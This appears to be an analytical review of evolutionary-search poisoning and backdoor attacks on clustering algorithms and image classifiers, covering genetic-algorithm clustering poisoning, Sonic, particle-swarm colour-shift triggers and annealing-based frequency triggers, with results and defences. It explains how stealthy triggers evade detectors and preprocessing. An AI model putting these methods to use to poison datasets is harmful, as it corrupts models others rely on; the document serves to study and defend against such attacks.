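Candidate B scored worse than doing nothing, but it contained the shift missing from A's chain. A search that only improved its best candidate would have discarded B. The result still depended heavily on luck, because when crossover chooses evenly between A and B, only one in four offspring merges the clusters.

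### An attack with 110 queries

The attacker of Cinà and colleagues sees the whole dataset and can submit altered versions of it to the victim, but does not know which clustering algorithm the victim uses. Each evaluation is a victim query that returns a complete grouping. Let $X$ be the dataset, with $n$ samples and $d$ features, and $C(X)$ the victim's grouping of it. The attacker looks for a noise matrix $\varepsilon$, or mask, that solves

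$$\min_{\varepsilon}\; \phi\big(C(X),\, C(X+\varepsilon)\big) + \lambda\, \|\varepsilon\|_0\, \|\varepsilon\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\varepsilon_{ij}| < \delta, \quad \varepsilon_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin T$$

The constraints let the attacker alter only the samples in a set $T$, and each feature by less than $\delta$. In the penalty, $\|\varepsilon\|_0$ is the number of altered entries and $\|\varepsilon\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest alteration. For $\phi$, Cinà and colleagues use adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, corrected for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. Two other similarity measures gave much the same results.

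They set $\lambda = 1/(255\,nd)$, which makes the penalty tiny. In their strongest attack on clothing images, which alters 480 of 1,600 images by up to the full range of a pixel, the penalty cannot exceed about 0.0012. It therefore affects only the choice between masks that do practically the same damage.

A textbook genetic algorithm with a population of 50 would use up 110 queries in little more than two generations. Cinà and colleagues start with a single random mask and add one per generation, so each generation takes one query. They choose an earlier mask at random, weighted by $e^{-\text{score}}$, and cross it with the newest one with crossover probability 0.85. Mutation then adds random noise to each entry with probability 0.05, clips the result to the limit, and resets entries to zero with probability 0.001. The algorithm never removes a mask from the population, which is the most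 extreme form of elitism.

Selection in this scheme is weak. Scores run from about 0 to 1, so a perfect mask gets at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of a useless one. In a population with one perfect mask and 99 useless ones, the chance of picking the perfect one is about 2.7%.

Cinà and colleagues found that the plain search converged slowly, so they added a heuristic, which is probably why 110 queries are enough. They estimate each cluster's centre by averaging its samples, and force every entry of the mask to push its feature from the victim cluster's centre towards the target cluster's. They also choose $T$ to be the members of the victim cluster nearest to the target centre. Even the first random mask therefore moves the most easily moved samples in a useful direction. Their main experiments don't compare the full search with random masks pushed in the same direction, which would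 show how much the evolution adds.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Cinà and colleagues prove that their algorithm almost surely reaches a global optimum, meaning that the probability of finding the best permitted mask tends to 1 as the number of generations grows. The proof treats the attack as an instance of the Abstract Genetic Algorithm, a general scheme that also covers simulated annealing. It relies mainly on two facts, that repeated mutation can turn any permitted mask into any other with positive probability and that the search never loses the best mask it has found. Because a computer can represent only finitely many masks, the search will eventually find the best one if it keeps running.

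The theorem is stronger than any available for gradient estimates, which lead at best to a stationary point, and it requires no smoothness or convexity. But it gives no convergence rate, and random search over the same finite set has the same guarantee.

The search could take an enormous number of generations to find the best mask. Suppose the attacker alters eight images of 784 pixels, and the current mask differs from the best one in all 6,272 entries. The chance that one round of mutation changes every entry is $0.05^{6272}$, or about 1 in $10^{8160}$, and the new values would also have to be right. The search may get there sooner by small steps, but the theorem does not guarantee that, let alone within 110 generations.

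All the reported attacks used the direction heuristic, which limits the theorem to the best mask that pushes in the prescribed directions. A better mask may exist outside that set. The theorem also assumes that each mask has one fixed score, but K-means++, one of the attacked algorithms, starts from random centres, so the same mask can score differently on two runs.

### How much damage it did

The main experiments covered three datasets:

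- FashionMNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 800 ankle boots and 800 shirts.
- CIFAR-10, with 1,600 pictures of aeroplanes, frogs and cars, which a pre-trained network had first turned into features.
- 20 Newsgroups, with 1,400 messages about baseball or gun politics, each reduced to 80 features.

On the images, Cinà and colleagues attacked K-means++, spectral clustering (which groups points after re-expressing them through their pairwise similarities) and Ward's method (which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union increases the spread least). On the messages, they attacked ensembles of K-means and spectral clustering, which run the algorithm several times and keep the grouping with the best-separated clusters. The AMI fell steadily for every method as the noise grew. Spectral clustering did worse than K-means++ on both sets of images, despite being more elaborate. Poison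 prepared on a separate sample of boots and shirts also degraded the clustering of images the attacker had never seen.

The AMI exaggerates the harm because it counts the altered samples. If an attacker changes an image of a boot until it looks like a shirt, an algorithm that groups it with the shirts is correct. The strongest attacks altered up to 60% of the victim cluster, so the AMI could fall sharply even if no clean sample changed clusters.

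A comparison with an earlier attack avoids this problem. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, looked for spill-over, where altering one sample moves others into the wrong cluster. Their method works without derivatives or knowledge of the clustering algorithm, but it assumes that a flat boundary can separate the clusters. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) had already used a genetic algorithm under the same assumption. Cinà and colleagues dropped the assumption and repeated the spill-over tests 20 times, with one altered sample and the same limit on the size of each change. They attacked Ward's method on the digit images and K-means++ on the other two datasets.

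| Data | Features altered, Chhabra | Samples moved, Chhabra | Features altered, Cinà | Samples moved, Cinà |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 3 and 2 | 413 | 2 | 30 | 12 |
| MNIST digits 4 and 1 | 152 | 11 | 75 | 12 |
| UCI digits 8 and 9 | 54 | 21 | 7 | 21 |
| UCI digits 4 and 1 | 14 | 24 | 7 | 24 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hand postures | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The genetic search altered fewer features every time and moved at least as many samples. This is the best evidence that it does real damage, since one poisoned sample cannot by itself account for a dozen moved samples. The evidence that its poison is harder to detect is weaker. Chhabra and colleagues designed their noise to escape an outlier test, whereas Cinà and colleagues only counted and measured the changes. On the digits 3 and 2, the 30 pixels altered by the genetic search typically changed by about a third of the brightness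 range, twice as much as the 413 pixels in the earlier attack. On the MNIST digits 4 and 1, the genetic search's total change was also larger, at 783 against 585 in straight-line distance.

Cinà and colleagues also tested whether the noise transfers to supervised classifiers. They attacked K-means++ on 2,000 test images of boots and shirts, then gave the altered images to two support vector machines, two random forests and a neural network, all trained on 60,000 clean images. The classifiers' accuracy on the two classes was 74% to 87% before the attack and fell as the noise grew. This is an evasion attack, since the classifiers had learned from clean data. They did not test whether the same images would harm a classifier trained on them.

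### Sonic and the cost of re-clustering

Running the victim on the whole dataset for every mask is practical for K-means with 1,600 images but becomes slow for density-based algorithms. The best known of these, DBSCAN, finds points with enough neighbours within a set radius, joins those that lie within that radius of each other, and leaves points in sparse areas unassigned, as noise. HDBSCAN*, a later version, adapts the radius to different parts of the data. The running time of both algorithms can grow with the square of the number of points.

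Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Sonic*, kept the genetic search and replaced the victim with a faster surrogate, FISHDBC. It approximates HDBSCAN* and can take in new points without starting again. FISHDBC stores the points in a graph that links near neighbours, and it finds the neighbours of a new point by following links instead of measuring the distance to every other point. The attack has three steps:

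1. Build the FISHDBC state once, from the clean points only.
2. For each mask, copy that state and insert the altered points.
3. Read off the new clusters and compute the score.

The copy keeps a failed mask's points from staying behind and distorting the next score, a problem attackers face when they test poison on a live victim.

This takes less computation because most distances are the same for every mask and don't need to be recomputed. With 4,000 points, there are about 8 million pairs. If the attacker alters 40 points, only about 159,000 pairs, or 2%, include an altered point. With 400 altered points, the share rises to 19%. An exact method that reused the old distances would therefore reduce the work by at most a factor of 50 in the first case and about 5 in the second.

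Villani and colleagues measured speed-ups in that region. They compared Sonic with the same kind of genetic search run directly on HDBSCAN*:

| Data | Speed-up at 1% poisoned | Speed-up at 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 4,000 images | 27 times | 8 to 10 times |
| CIFAR-10 features | 84 times | 22 times |

When 10% of the points change, the saving on MNIST is larger than reusing distances alone would allow, presumably because FISHDBC also skips computing most of the distances to the new points. When 1% change, the saving is smaller, probably because copying the state and extracting the clusters take time no matter how few points change.

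Sonic slows down as the poisoning rate rises, while the direct attack takes equally long at any rate. When Villani and colleagues raised the number of features from 100 to 2,000 on artificial data with 10% poison, Sonic's running time stayed roughly constant and the direct attack became much slower. Both attacks slowed as the dataset grew from 500 to 5,000 samples, but Sonic slowed less. Below about 200 features or 500 samples, Sonic was no faster. Five thousand samples is a small dataset, and the tests do not show how either attack behaves with millions.

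Sonic saves time only by making each evaluation faster, which reduces $c$ in the identity $C_{total} = N \times c$. It runs for 110 iterations, the same number as the attack of Cinà and colleagues, so $N$ has not changed. At 1% poison on MNIST, about 2,970 Sonic evaluations could run in the time of one direct attack, but Villani and colleagues did not test whether a longer search finds better poison. They report that every configuration converged in about 110 iterations, which is hard to judge because the runs stopped at 110. In the journal version, published in January 2026, they call genetic algorithms generally less efficient than other iterative methods and suggest trying particle swarms or Bayesian optimisation instead.

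With Sonic, the attacker does not need to query the victim, because a surrogate does the scoring. However, the attacker has to know which algorithm the victim uses and have a suitable incremental surrogate for it, and many clustering algorithms have none.

Despite the approximation, Sonic lowered the AMI of HDBSCAN* about as much as the direct attack did, across 240 combinations of poisoning rate and noise limit on each of three datasets and 81 on CIFAR-10. A more thorough neighbour search in FISHDBC brought the two attacks' results closer together but took longer.

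Their published score formula cannot be exactly what they computed. It adds 0.1 for every altered feature, so a mask with more than ten altered features would always score worse than no attack. They presumably scaled the number of altered features.

The convergence theorem of Cinà and colleagues, as stated, also does not cover Sonic's search. Sonic's mutation only pushes samples towards nearby ones in the clusters under attack, so the search may be unable to reach every permitted mask. Villani and colleagues studied convergence only by experiment.

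### Transfer between clustering algorithms

Villani and colleagues then ran five other algorithms on the poisoned data they had made using the surrogate for HDBSCAN*. The table shows the AMI between the clean and poisoned groupings, so 1 means no damage. The noise limit was 0.2 in the weaker attack on each dataset and 0.5 in the stronger.

| Victim | MNIST, 1% | MNIST, 10% | Newsgroups, 5% | Newsgroups, 10% |
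|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

DBSCAN* is a variant of DBSCAN that counts more border points as noise. The linkage methods start with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters, but they measure closeness differently. Single linkage uses the nearest pair of points, so a thin chain of poisoned samples can join two large clusters, as in the example with eight points. Density-based methods have a similar weakness. Complete linkage uses the furthest pair and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs, and a few points in the gap hardly change either measure. This probably explains why 1% poison severely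 disrupted the MNIST groupings of the first three algorithms and left the others almost unchanged.

The figures for DBSCAN* and single linkage are worth treating with some caution because they barely change with the attacker's budget. Either the weaker attack already did all the possible damage or something else keeps these scores low. It is hard to tell which, because Villani and colleagues give the quality of the clean clustering only for HDBSCAN* and its surrogate.

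The choice of surrogate also mattered. When they set FISHDBC to imitate DBSCAN* instead, the poison had almost no effect on HDBSCAN*, whose AMI on the newsgroup messages was 0.96 in both attacks. Demontis and colleagues found that, for classifiers, the surrogate should resemble the victim, and the same seems to hold here.

Neither Cinà and colleagues nor Villani and colleagues tested a defence. The ensembles come closest to one, since people use them to make clustering more stable against random noise, but the genetic search still degraded them. Switching from single linkage to complete linkage or Ward's method would have stopped the weaker MNIST attack, but an attacker who knew of the switch could search against the new algorithm. Cinà and colleagues searched against Ward's method and moved a dozen digits by altering one.

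## Particle swarms and the colour-shift backdoor

Unlike a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm keeps the same candidates throughout and moves them. Kennedy and Eberhart, in *Particle Swarm Optimization* (1995), developed the method from simulations of bird flocks. Each simulated bird steered partly towards the best feeding place it had found and partly towards the best place any bird had found.

Each candidate, or particle, has a position $x$, which lists its values for the unknowns, and a velocity $v$, which is the step it takes. The search also stores each particle's personal best $p$, the best position that the particle has visited, and the swarm best $g$, the best position that any particle has visited. In every iteration, each particle moves by the rule

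$$v \leftarrow \omega v + c_1 r_1 (p - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

The inertia weight $\omega$ sets how much of the last step carries over. The attraction weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly the two bests pull. The factors $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each coordinate. Kennedy and Eberhart used 2 for both attraction weights, so that each pull would overshoot its target about half the time. Their formula had no inertia weight. Shi and Eberhart added it in 1998, according to a review by Bonyadi and Michalewicz, *Particle Swarm Optimization for Single Objective Continuous Space Problems*.

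Here is one update with three unknowns, $\omega = 0.1$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 2$:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Velocity | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Personal best | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Swarm best | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| $r_1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $r_2$ | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| New velocity | −0.198 | −0.064 | −0.120 |
| New position | 0.102 | 0.036 | 0.080 |

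For the first coordinate, the new velocity is $0.1 \times 0.02 + 2 \times 0.5 \times (0.20 - 0.30) + 2 \times 0.25 \times (0.10 - 0.30) = -0.198$. In the second and third coordinates, the particle moves past both bests. Overshooting takes the swarm to positions it has not yet tried. The attacker then evaluates the new position and updates either best that it improves on.

### A trigger of three numbers

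*Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a particle swarm to choose a backdoor trigger for image classifiers. The trigger adds the same colour shift $t = (t_1, t_2, t_3)$ to every pixel, so the search has only three unknowns, whatever the image size. People recognise objects more by shape than by colour, so a slightly tinted photograph of a dog still looks ordinary.

The attacker is a data provider who shifts the colours of some training images, labels them with a target class and publishes the dataset. The attacker knows nothing about the victim model and has no control over its training.

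The three numbers can stand for red, green and blue, or for the coordinates of another colour space. Jiang and colleagues tried six colour spaces and used LUV, which separates lightness from colour, for their main results.

### What one evaluation involves

The obvious fitness is the attack success rate of a fully trained victim, which the attacker can't measure here and which would take too long anyway. Jiang and colleagues instead train a small surrogate for a few epochs, or passes through its training data, and use its loss on the triggered images:

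$$O(t) = \sum_{x \in D_p} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_s(x + t),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of poisoned samples, $f_s$ is the surrogate, $y_t$ is the target label and CE is the cross-entropy loss. A low value means the surrogate has quickly learned to connect the shift with the target class. The training data must also include clean images of other classes, since otherwise the surrogate could reach a low loss by always predicting the target.

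According to *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023), the swarm has 200 particles and runs for 20 iterations, and each evaluation trains the surrogate for five epochs. Including the starting positions, the search needs

$$200 + 200 \times 20 = 4{,}200$$

evaluations, or 21,000 epochs. If a full training run took 100 epochs, this would equal 210 full runs of the surrogate.

The reported search times are surprisingly short, at 1.79 hours for CIFAR-10 (about 1.5 seconds per evaluation) and 3.79 hours for ImageNet (about 3.2 seconds). Training the surrogate for five epochs on the full ImageNet training set would mean processing about 6.4 million images in those 3.2 seconds, so it must have trained on a small sample, unless many machines shared the work. Jiang and colleagues mention that architecture searches save time by training on a subset, but they do not give its size.

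### Keeping the images natural

A large shift is easy for a model to learn but easy for a person to notice. The search therefore constrains three measures of similarity between each original image and its shifted version, averaged over the poisoned samples.

The first is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

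where MSE is the mean squared change in the pixel values. PSNR is in decibels, and higher means more similar. The limit is at least 20, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.1, or a tenth of the full range.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

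In each window, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean brightnesses, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over its windows. Identical images score 1, and the attack must keep the score at or above 0.9.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the responses of a pre-trained network to the two images:

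$$\mathrm{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat x^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat y^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\|^2$$

Here $\hat x^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ are the normalised responses at one position in layer $l$, which has $H_l \times W_l$ positions. The weights $w_l$ multiply the responses channel by channel and come from fitting the measure to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and the limit is at most 0.02.

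This trigger lowers SSIM only slightly, except in dark areas. Adding a constant to a window changes neither its variance nor its covariance with the original, so the second factor in the formula stays at 1. A shift of 0.1 gives a score of 0.98 in a window of medium brightness (0.5) and 0.80 in a dark window (0.1).

Each broken limit adds a penalty equal to the amount by which the shift misses it, for instance $\max(0,\, 20 - \mathrm{PSNR})$. Jiang and colleagues add a weighted sum of the three penalties to the loss. They also rank any shift that meets every limit above any that does not. Shifts that meet the limits are ranked by loss and the others by penalty, lowest first. A shift that meets the limits has no penalty, so adding the penalty to the loss affects only the attacker's choice of the first swarm best.

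The weights were supposed to balance the three measures, but the published formula gives the most weight to the measure with the largest excess, because it weights each by its share of the swarm's total excess. If the average excesses were 8 decibels of PSNR, 0.1 of SSIM and 0.1 of LPIPS, PSNR would receive about 98% of the weight, and the other two would hardly affect the ranking of shifts that break the limits.

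Suppose the particle in the example above is a shift in red, green and blue, and its move raises its PSNR from 13.3 to 22.2 decibels. Its old personal best had a PSNR of only 17.0 decibels, so if the new position also meets the other two limits, it becomes the personal best regardless of its loss.

The penalties affect most particles at the start, because each coordinate begins at a random value between 0 and 0.5. In red, green and blue, a PSNR of 20 or more requires a shift no longer than about 0.17, if few pixels reach the ends of their range. Only about 2% of the starting volume is that close to zero, so around four of the 200 particles would start within the limit.

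### Success rates

These are the results in per cent at a poisoning rate of 5%. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

| Data | Victim | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 89.77 | 97.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 66.86 | 65.86 | 96.27 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 93.33 | 93.36 | 99.70 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 71.67 | 69.11 | 98.16 |

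At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack success rate was still 93% to 96%. At 10%, it was about 99% or higher, but clean accuracy on the traffic signs dropped to 87.60%, which a developer might notice.

A longer journal version, Jiang, Li and colleagues' *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, repeats these attack success rates. It lists VGG-16 as the network for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-34 for the traffic signs, so at least one of the two papers' descriptions must be wrong. It also varies the limits on ImageNet. Stricter limits (PSNR of at least 24) reduced the attack success rate to 90.66%, and looser ones (at least 16) raised it to 99.13%.

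### How much the swarm contributes

Jiang and colleagues compared the swarm with a genetic algorithm, a grid search and a random shift, and concluded that the swarm was best. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent and the search time in hours.

| Search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 97.55 (1.79 h) | 96.27 (3.71 h) | 99.70 (1.81 h) | 98.16 (3.79 h) |
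| Genetic | 95.90 (3.22 h) | 96.41 (6.30 h) | 98.87 (3.17 h) | 99.27 (6.89 h) |
| Grid | 98.17 (5.33 h) | 98.01 (10.97 h) | 99.24 (5.43 h) | 99.39 (11.68 h) |
| Random | 92.02 | 83.54 | 91.33 | 87.09 |

Grid search found better triggers than the swarm on three of the four datasets. The argument for the swarm is therefore its speed, which depends on how many candidates each method was allowed. Grid search took three times as long as the swarm on every dataset. If each evaluation took equally long, the grid had about 12,600 candidates, or about 23 values per coordinate. A grid with 16 values per coordinate would have 4,096 candidates, slightly fewer than the swarm evaluated, and might do just as well because there are only three unknowns. Jiang and colleagues report no such test.

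The genetic algorithm's times are also hard to interpret. It took 70% to 80% longer than the swarm, probably because it ran with a larger population or for more rounds. With the same settings, it would need about as many evaluations as the swarm, and recombining lists of three numbers takes almost no time.

The random baseline matters most here because it comes closest to showing what the trigger can do without a search. The table of search times has only a dash for it, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues drew one shift and used it without scoring alternatives. They do not say whether the shift had to meet the similarity limits. The baseline reached 84% to 92%, and the swarm added 6 to 13 percentage points. If a random search scored 4,200 draws, about four would differ from the best shift by at most 5% of the range in each of the three coordinates, provided the best shift is not near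 the edge of the range.

The comparison cannot separate the swarm's contribution from the trigger's, because no two methods had the same known budget and there are no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. Other results suggest that the trigger deserves most of the credit:

- The choice of colour space matters about as much as the search. With the swarm, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 90.32% in red, green and blue to 99.16% in XYZ, another standard colour space. The random shift in LUV did better than the searched shift in red, green and blue.
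- Greyscale images leave only one unknown, the change in brightness. In *Appendix for Color Backdoor* the attack success rate was over 99% on both handwritten digits and clothing.
- The light of a phone torch worked as a trigger more than 98% of the time on ImageNet. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues used three coloured lenses on a stop sign instead and reached 96% to 99%. They apparently bought the lenses rather than searching for their colours.
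- Four different surrogates led the swarm to different shifts, yet the attack success rate stayed between 97.0% and 98.1% against three victim architectures. Many shifts are evidently good enough.

An experiment in the journal version helps explain why. Jiang and colleagues used the same swarm for an evasion attack, searching for a separate colour shift for each image that would fool a model trained on clean data. Random shifts succeeded 59% to 69% of the time and the swarm 97% to nearly 100%, so the search added 28 to 39 percentage points. An evasion attacker has to find a weakness that the model already has. When a poisoner plants a shift in the training data, the model learns to respond to it, so almost any shift that is large and consistent enough will work.

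The journal version leaves grid search out of the backdoor comparison and again concludes that the swarm has the advantage. The general method does not depend on a swarm. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for a small change to a robot's starting joint positions, and likewise penalises changes that exceed a limit.

### Preprocessing and backdoor detectors

Many subtle triggers stop working if the defender processes images before classifying them. Jiang and colleagues tested three such defences. DeepSweep fine-tunes the model on transformed images and also transforms the test images. ShrinkPad shrinks each image by two pixels and fills the border with zeros. The third defence is JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 as percentages. BadNets uses a patch as its trigger, Refool uses artificial reflections, and Filter uses an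 Instagram filter.

| Attack | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.98 | 54.64 | 75.20 | 41.56 |
| Refool | 92.47 | 86.37 | 93.51 | 44.57 |
| Filter | 99.14 | 85.56 | 92.57 | 23.16 |
| Colour shift | 97.55 | 87.64 | 93.61 | 96.89 |

The colour shift has a clear advantage only under JPEG compression, since Refool and Filter nearly match it elsewhere. JPEG mostly discards fine detail and preserves the average colour of each small block, which is almost all that a uniform shift changes.

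Jiang and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the search. However, their fitness function measures only how easily a surrogate model learns the trigger, and they score each candidate without compressing or shrinking the images. A trigger that is easy to learn may also be harder to destroy, but testing that would require running the random colour shift through the same defences.

The attack also evaded several detectors, mostly because they look for local triggers. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a small pattern that sends any image to one class, and it gave the poisoned model almost the same score as a clean one. Grad-CAM maps the image regions behind a prediction, and its maps for clean and shifted images looked alike. STRIP blends a suspect image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it would if the image carried a robust patch trigger. Blending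 destroys the colour shift, so the prediction changes as it does for a clean image.

Spectral Signature, which looks for unusual internal features, did not separate shifted images from clean ones either. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. The attack success rate stayed above the clean accuracy throughout pruning, which stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by 8 points.

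### Defences aimed at colour

The journal version tests several defences better suited to a defender who expects a colour trigger. Adding random colour changes to the training images left the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at 91.09%. Reducing each colour channel to three bits left it at 96.17%, while clean accuracy fell to 71.18%. Shifting each test image at random by up to 0.2 reduced the attack success rate to 64.21% and clean accuracy to 72.60%.

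Removing the colour altogether worked far better. Jiang and colleagues convert each test image to greyscale and recolour it with a separate network, DDColor. They also train the classifier with random colour changes so that it can handle the recoloured images. When they trained DDColor on clean data, the attack success rate was 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and clean accuracy was 87.52%, only about two points lower than without the defence. Training DDColor on the poisoned dataset, which may be all a defender has, still gave 7.32% and 85.35%. A network trained on different images, such as ImageNet, stopped the attack equally well but reduced clean accuracy to 76.05%.

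This defence has an obvious gap, because converting to greyscale preserves brightness, and the attack on greyscale digits and clothing used only a brightness shift. Such a trigger might be harder to learn from natural photographs, which vary more in brightness, but Jiang and colleagues did not test a brightness-only trigger against recolouring.

The small number of unknowns also helps the defender. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches a family of possible triggers for one with a high attack success rate on a suspect model. Neural Cleanse failed because it looked for a patch, but a defender could use *DeBackdoor*'s approach to search colour shifts. Testing a grid of 4,096 shifts on 100 clean images would take about 410,000 predictions and no training, whereas the attacker had to train a surrogate 4,200 times.

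## Annealing and multi-objective evolution for frequency triggers

The colour-shift trigger changes every pixel by the same amount. A frequency trigger instead adds a faint pattern of waves that brightens some pixels and darkens others. The attacker must choose which waves to add and how strong to make them.

### An image as a sum of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of $N$ pixels $x(0), \dots, x(N-1)$ as a sum of $N$ cosine waves. The coefficient of wave $k$, which says how much of that wave the row contains, is

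$$F(k) = V(k) \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n) \cos\left[\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}\right]$$

with $V(0) = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $V(k) = \sqrt{2/N}$ for the other waves. Wave 0 is flat, so its coefficient records the overall brightness. Waves with a higher $k$ rise and fall faster. Adding all the waves together again gives back the original pixels exactly.

For a row of four pixels with values 100, 110, 120 and 130, the coefficients are 230, −22.3, 0 and −1.6. The brightness changes smoothly along the row, so the two slowest waves capture nearly all of the pattern. Most photographs are like this, and JPEG compression takes advantage of it by rounding each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, with larger steps for the fast waves because people hardly notice errors there.

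Suppose the steps are 10, 10, 40 and 40, and an attacker adds 12 to one coefficient:

| | Wave 0 | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 230 | −22.3 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Original, compressed | 230 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 added to wave 1, compressed | 230 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 added to wave 3, compressed | 230 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

The slow trigger still shifts its coefficient by 10 after compression, while the fast one has vanished. Blurring also weakens fast waves most, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels their quick ups and downs but barely changes a slow wave.

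For a whole image, the DCT runs along both the rows and the columns, so each coefficient is the weight of a pattern that combines a vertical wave with a horizontal one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 coefficients per colour channel, with those for the lowest frequencies in the top-left corner of the grid.

Because the transform is linear, adding a fixed amount to one coefficient of every image adds the same wave pattern to each, except where pixel values are clipped to their valid range. A constant shift in red, green and blue is the special case that changes only the zero-frequency component.

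### Accepting a worse candidate

Simulated annealing takes its name from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into a state with few defects. The search holds one current candidate and proposes a small change to it. If the change improves the score, the search accepts it. If the change makes the score worse by $\Delta$, the search accepts it with probability

$$e^{-\Delta / T}$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. A high temperature lets the search wander almost freely. As $T$ falls, the search accepts fewer and fewer setbacks, until it only climbs.

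The regression example with three clean points shows why this can help. There, a valley where the score is zero separates the weaker peak, at 0.020, from the best corner, at 0.153. At $T = 0.02$, annealing accepts a drop to the valley with probability $e^{-1}$ (about 37%) from the weaker peak and $e^{-7.7}$ (about 0.05%) from the corner. The search can therefore easily leave the weaker peak but will rarely leave the corner. At $T = 0.002$, it would accept the drop from the weaker peak only about once in 20,000 attempts, so a search that cools too early gets stuck much as gradient ascent does.

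Unlike random search, annealing proposes neighbours of the current candidate, so it can build on what it has found, and it sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

### LFBA

*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (LFBA; Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its search for a frequency trigger as simulated annealing. The attacker has the same access and knowledge as in the colour-shift attack.

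The trigger consists of three positions, called frequency bands, in the grid of coefficients, and an amount to add at each. The positions must lie in the lowest-frequency 18.3% of the grid. For CIFAR-10, this is about 187 of the 1,024 positions, which leaves about 1.07 million ways to choose three. Each amount can be at most $\epsilon$, which is 0.1 for handwritten digits, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 1.5 for larger images.

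The fitness, which the search tries to lower, has two terms:

$$\sum_{x \in D_p} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_s(x'),\, y_t\big) \;+\; \big\|\mathcal{D}(x' - x)\big\|_2$$

Here $x'$ is the triggered version of image $x$, $f_s$ is the surrogate, $y_t$ is the target label and $\mathcal{D}$ is the DCT. The first term is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss on the poisoned samples, as in the colour-shift attack. For each candidate, the attacker trains a partly trained surrogate on the poison for a few more epochs, then measures the loss. The second term is the size of the change, which is the same in pixels and frequencies because the DCT, with the constants given above, preserves distances.

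The printed formula leaves the balance between the two terms unclear. It sums the loss over the poisoned samples, and poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 gives 2,500 of them, so lowering the average loss by 0.001 lowers the first term by 2.5. The second term for one image cannot exceed 1.5, even if the trigger uses all three colour channels. Under the formula as printed, a tiny reduction in average loss would therefore outweigh any reduction in stealth. If the experiments averaged the loss instead, stealth would count for much more.

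The retraining step has a similar problem. As printed, the algorithm trains the surrogate on the poisoned samples alone, without the clean images that would keep it from always predicting the target label. The experiments probably included some clean images.

### Where the annealing went

The algorithm in the preprint lowers the temperature by a fixed fraction $\alpha$ after every $I$ candidates and stops when it falls below a final value $T_f$. Starting from $T_0$, the number of evaluations is

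$$N = 1 + I \left( \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(T_0/T_f)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)} \right\rfloor + 1 \right)$$

The preprint gives no values for these settings and no running time, so readers cannot work out from it how much computation the search took. With 10 candidates per temperature, a cooling fraction of 0.1 and a final temperature one-hundredth of the initial one, the search would take 441 evaluations.

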